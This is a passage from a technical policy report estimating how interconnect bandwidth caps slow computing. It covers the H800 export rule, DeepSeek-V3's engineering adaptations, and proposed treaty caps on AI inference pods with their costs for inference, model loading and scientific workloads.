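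This holds only if the program was the best available for the fast network. Suppose it takes 3 hours at full bandwidth and 3.3 hours under the cap, a slowdown of 1.1. If a better program takes 1 hour at full bandwidth and 2 hours under the cap, the cap really doubles the time. Programs can differ this much in speed. *CCL-Bench 1.0* found that the same job on the same hardware can take up to three times as long with one training framework as with another, even after tuning how the work is divided. A test should therefore start from well-tuned software.

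The gap between the lasting loss and the upper estimate depends on the job. Park and colleagues' program keeps a copy of the model in CPU memory so that machines don't have to collect it twice per step. This raised throughput by up to 41% when they trained all of a model's parameters. Many users instead adapt a finished model by training a small add-on, often less than 1% of its size. The rest of the model never changes, so each machine can keep its share permanently. This cut traffic between machines by more than 99% and raised throughput up to 100-fold. A test using the old software would therefore greatly overstate the lasting loss for such a job.

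The upper estimate also applies only to the conditions of the test. The largest throttled job described here used 64 GPUs, and the test capped only one of the job's 16 machines. A larger cluster could lose more through congestion, and an enforcement device could add delays that lowering a network card's speed does not reproduce. Adapting to lower bandwidth also takes resources that run time does not measure, such as programmers' work, trial runs to find new settings, and the 2 TB of CPU memory in each of Kim and colleagues' machines.

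## Export-limited chips and DeepSeek-V3

US export controls limited the interconnect bandwidth available to companies for much longer than any throttling test. From October 2022 to October 2023, NVIDIA could sell its fastest AI chips to China without a licence only if it slowed either their links or their computing, and it slowed the links. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on these chips and described in detail how it adapted to the lower bandwidth.

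### The 600 GB/s threshold

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on 7 October 2022, according to a public briefing by Kendler (2022), then the official in charge of export administration. The rule set thresholds for both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, as ICLE, a law and economics think tank, notes, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed To Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022) quotes the bandwidth criterion, an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", with a threshold of 600 GB/s. This rate excluded connections to memory.

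NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same machine. The speeds below are totals for both directions.

| Original chip | NVLink | Export version | NVLink | Cut in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | A800 | 400 GB/s | 1.5-fold |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | H800 | 400 GB/s | 2.25-fold |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on their hardware, confirms the H800 figures. Because the export threshold was a fixed number, the newer chip needed a larger cut in bandwidth.

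In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect bandwidth from the criteria. Since then, a chip has needed a licence if it exceeds the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density (performance relative to chip area). The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the change was meant to stop buyers from using more, smaller chips to get round the rule. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau also wanted to cover chips that had escaped the first rule but were still useful for training advanced AI.

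The H800 was one of these chips. The rule measures a chip's performance in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that the H800 peaks at about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is 4,800, so only the H800's slower links had kept it outside the controls.

A limit on computing power alone is also easier to write. In CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, the analyst Bill Drexel contrasts it with the search for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". But such a limit also covers less powerful chips, possibly including those for video games.

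Interconnect bandwidth has since reappeared in one narrower export control. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* reports that in April 2025 the US government imposed new controls on the H20, a later NVIDIA chip for China. The licence requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. But the United States later decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the same 900 GB/s links as the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists shipment caps, outside testing and priority for US customers among the conditions for the newer licences, but no requirement for slower links.

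### How DeepSeek-V3 used the slower links

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 GPUs, eight per machine.

NVLink on the H800 carries 200 GB/s in one direction, of which about 160 is usable. Each GPU also has a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card for traffic between machines, which carries 50 GB/s, about 40 of it usable. Zhao and colleagues say the eight cards per machine compensate for the slower NVLink. However, the H100 machines in Kim and colleagues' throttling experiment also had one 400 Gb/s card per GPU, so the cards are not an addition to what machines with the uncapped chip had. The export rule slowed traffic within a machine but not between machines.

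The adaptation most clearly tied to the cap was avoiding tensor parallelism during training. Tensor parallelism splits matrix multiplications across GPUs, which then have to add up their partial results several times per layer. This traffic normally runs over NVLink, and Zhao and colleagues found the method inefficient at the H800's link speed. Avoiding it meant spreading the model over fewer GPUs, so each GPU needed more memory. DeepSeek made room by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, keeping others in 8-bit form, and moving a running average of the model's weights to CPU memory.

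DeepSeek instead divided the model by layers, in a pipeline of 16 stages, and by experts. Each layer with experts has 256 to choose from, 32 on each of eight machines. Each token goes to eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token. If the eight chosen experts were on eight different machines, the token would have to cross InfiniBand up to eight times.

DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. One copy of the token travels to each machine over InfiniBand, and NVLink then passes it on to the right GPUs. The limit halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic. The average reduction is only about a quarter, because eight experts picked at random would fall on about 5.3 of the eight machines.

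DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that traffic. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so the round trip took three bytes per value instead of four.

In DeepSeek-V3's training, communication between machines took about as long as computing, so doing one after the other would have taken twice as long as computing alone. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs a piece of work moving forward through the model with another moving backward. One is computed while data for the other is exchanged with the experts. According to the technical report, nearly all the exchange overlaps with computation.

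DualPipe feeds data into the pipeline from both ends and needs two copies of the model's parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the two-way arrangement later turned out to be unnecessary.

Finally, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, or 15%, for communication. These units forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up results and converted number formats. If computing speed is proportional to the number of units left, computing takes 132/112 = 1.18 times as long. In LogGP terms, this is overhead. Not all of this loss comes from the export rule, because the units mainly serve traffic between machines, and an H100 would need some for the same purpose.

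The same is true of the routing limit and DualPipe. Both deal with the InfiniBand network, which the rule did not slow. The slower NVLink made DeepSeek rely more on that network, but a company with H100s could also have benefited from both methods.

### What a model with fixed software predicts

Since the H800's NVLink has 1/2.25 of the H100's bandwidth, the longest-chain argument says that a fixed program can take at most 2.25 times as long on it. The prediction below this ceiling depends on how much the program uses NVLink. Let r be the time an H100 spends on NVLink transfers divided by the time it spends on everything else. Without overlap,

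slowdown = (1 + 2.25·r) / (1 + r)

With perfect overlap, and r no greater than 1, the slowdown is 2.25·r or 1, whichever is larger.

| r on the H100 | Slowdown, no overlap | Slowdown, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 2.25 |

DeepSeek reports equal times for computing and for communication between machines. The table covers traffic inside machines, so that ratio is not a reason to use the last row.

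We can roughly estimate r by imagining that DeepSeek had used ordinary tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of each machine. In every layer, the GPUs would sum their results twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each sum covers 7,168 values per token, or 14.3 kilobytes at 16 bits per value. In a ring all-reduce over eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount. With four sums in each of the 61 layers, each GPU would send 6.1 megabytes per token.

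At the H800's usable 160 GB/s, these transfers take 38 microseconds per token. They take 17 microseconds on the H100 if it can also use 80% of its nominal bandwidth. In the actual run, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, so each machine took 81 microseconds per token. If that time stayed the same and none of the transfers overlapped with it, a token would take 98 microseconds on the H100 and 119 on the H800, a predicted slowdown by a factor of about 1.2.

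By the same numbers, avoiding tensor parallelism cuts the time per token by 32% on the H800 and by 17% on the H100, provided that the model still fits in memory. The bandwidth cap roughly doubled the benefit, but avoiding tensor parallelism would have been worthwhile even without the cap.

Replaying DeepSeek's finished program at H100 link speeds would give a different answer, showing almost no gain. According to the technical report, NVLink can pass a token on to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy. With eight experts on four machines, each copy has to reach only two on average. NVLink is therefore idle for more than a third of the exchange even on the H800, and a faster NVLink would not shorten the exchange. An analyst could misread the replay as proof that the cap had not reduced performance. But the recording already includes DeepSeek's adaptations to the cap,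 and it does not show what DeepSeek could have done with the faster network.

### How large the true loss could be

The true loss is the difference between DeepSeek's run and the best run the company could have made on the same number of H100s. The 2.25-fold ceiling limits that difference. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours. If no faster program existed for the H800, the best H100 program must have needed at least 2.664/2.25 = 1.18 million GPU-hours, because a program that needed fewer would have taken less than 2.664 million on the H800s.

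The bandwidth cap therefore added between zero and 1.48 million GPU-hours to the training run. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, the added time cost at most about $3 million. The run took 54 days and would have taken at least 24 days on H100s.

Narrowing this range would require a matched run on H100s, and DeepSeek published none. It did publish a matched comparison of two InfiniBand network layouts, in which Zhao and colleagues trained V3 at 272.80 billion tokens a day with eight separate planes and 272.52 billion without them. A similar test on H800s and H100s, even for a few hours, would measure the slowdown for DeepSeek's program, but not the slowdown relative to the best program for the H100.

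Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with other companies' models can't isolate the performance loss from reduced interconnect bandwidth. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion. A tenfold reduction in computation from the model's design would hide even the largest possible loss from the slower links.

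V3's computing speed is equally hard to interpret. Each GPU reached 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.7% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic. That would be a healthy share for a large 16-bit training run, but DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory are twice as fast. Some of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic may have been lost because the chips waited for data or used some of their processing units for communication.

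Export controls also affected the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say that policy and regulatory constraints limited it to just over 2,000. If throughput per GPU stayed the same, the full network would have finished the run in about a week. Having fewer chips could therefore have made the run take up to eight times as long, while slower links could have made it take at most 2.25 times as long. DeepSeek might not have bought that many chips anyway. The two effects would be hard to separate in a study of the whole period.

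### Engineering effort

DeepSeek's stated total training cost for V3, $5.6 million, is the price of 2.788 million GPU-hours. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training framework and communication routines, partly in low-level GPU instructions, and tuned the size of the data chunks sent between GPUs so that communication interfered less with computation.

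Zhao and colleagues developed a compressed number format for messages. It preserved accuracy better than the usual 8-bit formats, but they dropped it because converting to and from it would have added 50 to 100% overhead to the exchange. A published training time doesn't include the effort spent on failed attempts like this one, although an operator under a bandwidth cap has to make that effort too.

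Testing also uses computing time. DeepSeek first tried 8-bit training on two smaller models. The larger one was similar to its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, and was trained on about a trillion tokens. At 155 billion operations per token and the speed of the V3 run, one such test takes about 112,000 GPU-hours. A second run with 16-bit numbers, for comparison, brings the total to at least 224,000, or 8% of V3's main training run. In these tests, 8-bit training changed the training loss by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek would probably have wanted 8-bit training on unrestricted chips too, so the cap isn't responsible for all of this computing time, but the figure is a rough guide to how much checking a single change can take.

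The routing limit's effect on quality also needed checking, because the limit sometimes stops a token from reaching the experts that suit it best. Neither DeepSeek paper gives a figure for the resulting loss in quality.

Whether adaptation pays depends on the size of the job. If C is the cost of computing without the cap, S₁ the slowdown with the old program, S₂ the slowdown with the new one and E the cost of writing it, then adapting is worthwhile when

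E < (S₁ − S₂)·C

For a run of V3's size, going from 119 to 81 microseconds per token saves about $2.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, enough to pay several engineers. A research group whose run would cost $81,000 with the better program would save $38,000 by using it, not enough to pay one engineer for a year. The group should accept the slowdown unless someone else has already written the better program.

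DeepSeek has published some of its work, including the routines for exchanging tokens between experts. Other users of mixture-of-experts models can adopt these routines with little work, but they don't help weather services or chemistry groups, whose programs communicate in other patterns. A bandwidth cap could therefore leave a small lasting loss in AI training, where a few large companies pay for adaptations that many others share. The lasting loss could be larger in fields with many different programs and few programmers.

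### Designing chips for the rules

The H800 was an existing chip with slower links, but a manufacturer with more time can design a chip to suit the limits. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied such designs for large language model inference. They identified the chip features the rules restrict (total performance, device bandwidth and performance density), then searched a large range of designs that comply.

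The best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip at prefill, when the model processes the user's input, and 27% faster at decoding, when it generates the answer token by token. Decoding speed usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Because the bandwidth threshold exempted connections to memory, designers had more freedom to improve decoding.

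These gains reflect whole designs, so they do not isolate the effect of link bandwidth. They also compare restricted chips with each other, not with an unrestricted one. The 4% gain is small for a simulated result. *LLMCompass* (2024), an inference simulator that Ning and Wentzlaff helped develop, has an average error of 4.1% against real hardware, though errors partly cancel when both designs run in the same simulator.

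Ning and Wentzlaff also examined how well a rule's criteria predict a chip's performance. Chips with the same theoretical computing performance vary widely in speed on real workloads. Adding well-chosen architectural limits narrowed this range by a factor of up to 42.4. With such limits, a regulator could restrict AI performance more precisely and affect fewer other products, such as chips for video games.

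For inference, how much link bandwidth matters depends on how many chips serve the model together. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on V3's generation speed with the experts spread over many GPUs, each processing 32 tokens at a time. Each GPU must move about 6 megabytes per layer, which takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card. Two batches take turns on the network and the model has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With links of 900 GB/s in each direction, as in an NVIDIA rack that joins 72 GPUs, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

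The calculation treats communication as the only bottleneck, so an 18-fold increase in bandwidth produces an 18-fold increase in speed. Zhao and colleagues note that with long inputs, computing usually takes most of the time, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, links of 900 GB/s in each direction total three times the 2022 threshold. If the threshold had stayed in force, it could have slowed fast inference more with each generation of chips, even if it did little to slow V3's training.

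### A low cost or a hidden one

V3's performance supports the argument that the bandwidth cap did little harm. DeepSeek trained the model in less than two months and judged it comparable to leading closed models of its time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A comparison of restricted chips also supports the argument. The Next Platform considers the H800 much more useful than the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the 2023 rule and which has full-speed links but much less computing power. The US government had also dropped the bandwidth criterion before V3 appeared.

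On the other reading, the cap burdened DeepSeek in ways that a training time does not show. DeepSeek used processing units to handle messages, freed memory, limited the model's design, and did research that produced nothing usable. Its papers document all of this, but they do not show how much of the effort H100s would have saved. The calculation for tensor parallelism suggests that much of it would have been worthwhile on either chip.

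The first reading is more convincing for the computing cost of this one run, since even the ceiling of $3 million is small for a leading model. We can infer little from it about companies that tried to adapt and failed, because they had no successful model to write papers about. It also depends on how mild the cap was. The cap cut bandwidth inside each machine by a factor of 2.25, which left DeepSeek free to move its heaviest traffic to InfiniBand. A cap at the edge of a pod would restrict InfiniBand itself, by a factor of a hundred or more.

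## Caps proposed for AI inference pods

The treaty proposals would cut the bandwidth between pods by factors of thousands or millions. They assume that a pod serving a finished model exchanges little more than text with the outside, so a cap can slow training drastically without slowing inference. Whether lawful users would lose performance depends on how much traffic inference produces, and the answer differs greatly from one published cap to another.

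### The fixed set and the 1 Mb/s limit

Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the idea in 2024 as a "fixed set" of chips. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes it, each chip may connect only to the other chips in its pod. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find one. One drawback unrelated to bandwidth is that chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a fixed set makes them hard to replace. The paper lists the pod size and the bandwidth limit as open questions.

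Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggested figures for both in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would put the limit in the network equipment so that it also works with chips already in use. They take 128 GPUs as the pod size, using the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because most of its training used groups of 128 H100s, with each group holding one copy of the model.

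Scher and Thiergart start with training. After each step, a pod sends a two-byte correction for each of the 405 billion parameters, or about 810 GB in total. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the traffic is 131 GB/s in each direction. Published methods allow training with much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart assume that the pod sends 100 times less data each time and sends it 100 times less often, which reduces the traffic to 13.1 MB/s.

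For inference, they take Meta's figure of about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which becomes 40,000 on 128. The model knows 128,000 different tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The traffic into the pod is then

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s

Output is slower, at about 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. This cap is 1.5 times the inference estimate and about a hundredth of the training estimate, so the training run would take about 100 times as long.

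They present these numbers as an illustration and name throughput per GPU as a major source of error, because a larger pod may work more efficiently. The error has turned out to be large. In SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a cluster of 96 H100s processed 52,300 input tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine, about 21 times as many per GPU as in their illustration. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion, which explains a factor of about 11. At the same rate, 128 GPUs would take in 1.8 MB/s, or 14 times the suggested cap.

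### A prototype with four GPUs

In July 2026, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin published a prototype through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They connected two machines, each with two A100 GPUs, by 100 Gb/s Ethernet and recorded the traffic between them during inference. Text generation averaged about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s with one 1024×1024-pixel image requested every two seconds. Short videos caused less traffic because they take more computing, which leaves longer pauses between bursts. All three stayed below the suggested limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s).

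These results measure traffic and don't show how an enforced cap would affect performance. The monitor sampled traffic every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages. A burst of a second or two hardly shows in such an average, but a hard cap would delay it. The prototype also raises an alert at 2 GB per hour, which is an average of 556 KB/s. Image generation at its peak rate for an hour would send 2.5 GB and trigger the alert.

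The limit is also hard to apply to a larger pod. Even if all four GPUs shared the image work, 72 such GPUs would produce 18 times the traffic, or 12.6 MB/s if their peaks coincided. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this problem with their own, lower cap. They suggest restricting most pods to text and supervising those that handle images or video more closely, or compressing the data at the pod's edge.

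### A company's proposal for 1 Gb/s

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 1 Gb/s in each direction for a pod of 72 GPUs, averaged over 60 seconds. The company is developing a traffic-shaping system but had not yet built it at the time of the proposal. Anthropic's Claude produced the analysis behind the cap.

The pod is one of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, serving a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters, 400 billion of which are active for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, or 800 billion. At half its peak speed, the rack performs 360 quadrillion operations per second, so it can process at most 450,000 input tokens per second. A token of text averages four bytes, and tripling this to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated requests brings the input traffic to 5 to 6 MB/s. Images need more bytes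 per token, so a workload with many images could reach 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap of 125 MB/s is about twice the upper figure.

### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

The two calculations differ at every step, and the differences multiply.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 12 | 6 |
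| Extra allowance for images | none | 11-fold | 11 |
| Cap divided by estimated traffic | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Together these ratios account for the factor of 1,000. Per GPU the gap is nearly 1,800, because Lucid Computing's pod is smaller.

The number of bytes per token depends more on the output format than on the model. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya looked at OpenAI's streaming format, which wraps each output token in a message of about 250 bytes, with an identifier, a time stamp and the model's name. Using DeepSeek's production speeds, Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs would produce 385,000 output tokens per second, or 0.77 Gb/s in this format. With two bytes per token, the same output would take 0.006 Gb/s.

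The two proposals are also meant to stop different things. Scher and Thiergart want to slow any large training run about a hundredfold, so their cap has to be far below 13.1 MB/s. Lucid Computing's cap is nearly ten times that figure. Its design targets only models much larger than a pod can serve, and relies partly on a router that sends each request to a random pod. A regulator therefore cannot expect the looser cap alone to give the same protection as the stricter one with less performance loss.

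### A busy rack under each cap

If tokens are the only traffic, estimating the loss takes no simulator. Let R be the number of tokens a pod can process per second, b the bytes per token and B the cap. The threshold bandwidth is R·b, and

throughput under the cap / full throughput = B / (R·b), or 1 if that is smaller

MIRI's report estimates R for DeepSeek-R1 at about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. With 72 GPUs and two bytes per token, the pod needs 1.4 MB/s. A 1 Mb/s cap would hold it to about 9% of its throughput, and the report's 1 MB/s limit would hold it to about 69%.

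Recent benchmarks support the estimate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measured 11,532 tokens per second per GPU on a GB200 rack and 12,534 on its successor, the GB300. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports 441,740 output tokens per second from 68 GPUs in a GB200 rack. NVIDIA lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for a 72-GPU rack of its newest generation, Vera Rubin. The table shows the share of full throughput that each cap would allow.

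| Pod | Tokens per second | Bytes per token | Traffic | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's estimate | 720,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s | 9% | 69% | 100% |
| GB300, SemiAnalysis | 902,000 | 2 | 1.8 MB/s | 7% | 55% | 100% |
| Vera Rubin, NVIDIA | 1,183,000 | 2 | 2.4 MB/s | 5% | 42% | 100% |
| Lucid Computing's text estimate | 450,000 | 12 | 5.4 MB/s | 2% | 19% | 100% |
| GB200, CoreWeave, streamed output | 442,000 | 250 | 110 MB/s | 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
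| Vera Rubin, streamed output | 1,183,000 | 250 | 296 MB/s | 0.04% | 0.3% | 42% |

An operator could avoid the last two cases by sending bare tokens across the pod's edge and adding the packaging outside. The first three are harder to avoid. They count all tokens as travelling in one direction, so if half were inputs and half outputs, the shares at 1 Mb/s would double to between 11% and 17%. Giving each user faster answers also reduces the total number of tokens produced. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed from 93 to 162 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack's output fell to 4,192 tokens per second per GPU, and a 1 Mb/s cap would allow 21% of that.

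Compression could remove the loss. Scher and Thiergart think that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, and at MIRI's estimated speed, the 1 Mb/s cap no longer slows inference once tokens take 1.4 bits or fewer. Compression that strong would probably need a language model on each side of the link to predict the text, and running those models would use some of the computing that compression is meant to save.

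They also suggest smaller pods for operators who want higher throughput. At 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, 1 Mb/s is enough for six GPUs. But small pods are often inefficient. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared a rack of 72 GPUs on fast links with B200 servers, which use fast links to connect smaller groups of the same generation of chip. At 125 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack delivered 4.4 times the throughput of a GPU in the B200 servers. The rack's cost advantage shrank at higher speeds per user, and from about 225 tokens per second the B200 servers were cheaper.

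Any fixed cap will also become more restrictive as GPUs get faster. NVIDIA lists about 9,400 tokens per second per GPU for the GB300 and 16,400 for Vera Rubin on the same model, a rise of 75% in one generation. The throughput loss would grow accordingly, though its cost depends on the value of the lost tokens.

### How far the caps lie outside the tested range

Shah (2026), in *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures*, states that AI network cards need 800 Gb/s now and will need 1.6 to 3.2 Tb/s in the future. Several large training clusters already use a network designed for such speeds (*NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, 2026). With one 800 Gb/s card per GPU, a rack of 72 GPUs can exchange 57.6 Tb/s with systems outside the rack.

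| Cap on the rack | Cut from 57.6 Tb/s | Share per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 58,000-fold | 14 Mb/s |
| 1 MB/s | 7 million-fold | 111 kb/s |
| 1 Mb/s | 58 million-fold | 14 kb/s |

The throttling experiments on supercomputers and GPU clusters mostly cut bandwidth by factors of 2 to 20. The slowest links in the training runs described earlier carried 80 Mb/s, almost six times a GPU's share under the loosest of these caps. Recorded traces showed that bandwidth barely affects a small inference job, but only down to 10 Gb/s, which is ten times the loosest cap. A k-fold cut still slows a fixed program at most k-fold, but an upper bound of a 58,000-fold slowdown is too loose to help with budgeting.

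This matters little for token traffic, because the division above makes extrapolation unnecessary, but it does matter for everything else that crosses a pod's edge.

### Loading a model

The largest regular transfer in inference is the model itself. At 1 Mb/s, the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart accept that chips would be unusable if the limit applied without exceptions. They would occasionally turn the pod's two-speed switch to its 400 Gb/s setting, for example once every 48 hours. At that speed, the model loads in 16 seconds.

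Under such a timetable, a pod that crashes and loses its model at a random moment waits 24 hours on average for the next opening. With one crash a month, it would lose about 3% of its working time. Storing a copy of the model inside the pod would avoid this wait, but an operator who wants to switch to a different model at short notice would still have to wait for an opening.

The prototype had the same problem on a smaller scale, since loading the model exceeded the 1 MB/s limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list three remedies: judging traffic by its total over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or sending the model through a server that the inspectors trust. The trusted server would let inspectors check the weights before they enter the pod, but each new model would have to wait for the check. Loading is slow even under Lucid Computing's cap. Its 6 TB reference model takes 13 hours to load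 at 1 Gb/s.

### Traffic that the estimates leave out

Inference pods can also exchange data much bulkier than text. The table gives the time to move some typical amounts across one pod's edge.

| Data | Size | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights for a 671-billion-parameter model, one byte each | 671 GB | 62 days | 8 days | 1.5 hours |
| An add-on of 1% of that size | 6.7 GB | 15 hours | 1.9 hours | 54 seconds |
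| Cached context of 128,000 tokens, 1-trillion-parameter model | 2.4 GB | 5.4 hours | 40 minutes | 19 seconds |
| One GPU's exchange with experts, per generation step | 0.37 GB | 49 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 seconds |

The best measurements are for cached context. While a model processes an input, it stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, which it needs to generate the answer. Operators often process inputs on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they have to send the cache from one group to the other. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast one machine with eight H200 GPUs produces the cache. For inputs of 32,000 tokens, the rate was 60 Gb/s with MiniMax-M2.5, which keeps a full cache in every layer. It was 2.6 Gb/s with Ring-2.5-1T, in which only one layer in eight keeps a cache that grows with the input.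 Even with Ring-2.5-1T, a single machine would thus exceed Lucid Computing's cap for a whole rack.

This traffic matters only if the two groups are in different pods. Most operators keep them on one fast network, but the Moonshot team wants to separate them so each can use the chips that suit it best. In the team's model, 32 H200s process the longer inputs and send 13 Gb/s on average to 64 cheaper H20s in another cluster. This system handles about 15% more requests than a uniform cluster of the same cost. Any of the three caps would rule out this system, so the operator would lose about 13% of the possible throughput.

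Pods could also share caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but under these caps it would be quicker to recompute them. Moving the 128,000-token cache takes 19 seconds at 1 Gb/s, while eight H200s can recompute it in 7.4 seconds.

The amount of repeated work this causes depends on whether a user's next request returns to the same pod. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek found 342 billion of one day's 608 billion input tokens in its cache. Without the cache, it would have had to process 2.3 times as many tokens. The ratio is far higher for AI agents that write software, because each request repeats a long history. In the recorded coding sessions described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply a median of 99.2% of the input. At those medians, a pod with such a cache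 would process about 1,100 new tokens per request, and a pod without it would process 125 times as many.

Lucid Computing's random router would therefore slow lawful agents, even though the company's bandwidth cap would not. The traffic estimate allows for users sending their full history with every request, but the pod then spends most of its computing on text that another pod has already processed. The company says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

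Caching can also make token traffic larger than the earlier formula predicts, because a pod may receive many tokens that it does not have to process. At two bytes per token, the median coding request takes 2.2 seconds to send in full over a 1 Mb/s link. An operator could keep each user's history in the pod and send only the new part, as long as that user's requests always go to the same pod.

Some models run on more GPUs than either proposed pod would contain. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek generated answers on units of 18 machines, or 144 GPUs. Exchanging data with the model's experts takes at least about 15 milliseconds per token on the normal network. It would take about 3 seconds if just one GPU's share had to cross a pod's edge at 1 Gb/s. The operator would therefore have to fit the model into one pod, so the loss to estimate is the loss from running it on fewer GPUs.

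Reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. Many pods generate answers, a training system updates the model, and the pods then need the new weights. MIRI's report leaves this case to future work. If a treaty allowed such training for smaller models, the delay would depend on how often the weights change and whether the operator sends all of them or only an add-on. For a 671-billion-parameter model under a 1 Gb/s cap, each update would take an hour and a half to send in full, or less than a minute as an add-on.

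The proposals leave the effect on scientific programs an open question, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name weather simulation as a use they did not test. Earlier figures allow a rough estimate. MeteoSwiss needs eight GPUs for each version of its forecast, so each version would fit inside a pod, and only the weather data and the finished forecast would cross the pod's edge. A program that needs several pods would slow down much more. The laser simulation pF3D moved 2.6 TB in the tests on Quartz. If 1% of that had to cross one pod's edge, the transfer would take 58 hours at 1 Mb/s and three and a half minutes at 1 Gb/s.

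A strict cap on the bandwidth leaving a pod therefore in effect limits a tightly connected program to the machines in one pod, because using a second pod no longer saves time. The loss can then be estimated from a measured scaling curve, which is easier than modelling the network. If a pod held 64 machines of the kind in MareNostrum 5, the 9 km global forecast would still meet its one-hour target. The 2.8 km forecast, if it fitted in memory, would need up to 15 hours, eight times as long as on 512 machines.

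## From slowdown to economic loss

If a forecast takes eight times as long, the economic loss depends on how much machine time such forecasts use and whether extra machines could restore the old output. If they could not, the loss depends on what the lost or late results were worth. All of these are harder to measure than run time.

### Weighting slowdowns by machine time

A computing centre runs many programs, and a cap slows each by a different factor. Let w be a group of programs' share of machine-hours before the cap, and S the group's slowdown. To keep producing the same results, the centre needs

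K = w₁·S₁ + w₂·S₂ + w₃·S₃ + …

times its present capacity. Suppose a cap does not affect 70% of machine-hours, slows 20% by a factor of 1.1 and slows the last 10% tenfold. Then

K = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.92

The centre needs 92% more capacity, and the last tenth of the work accounts for 90 of those 92 percentage points.

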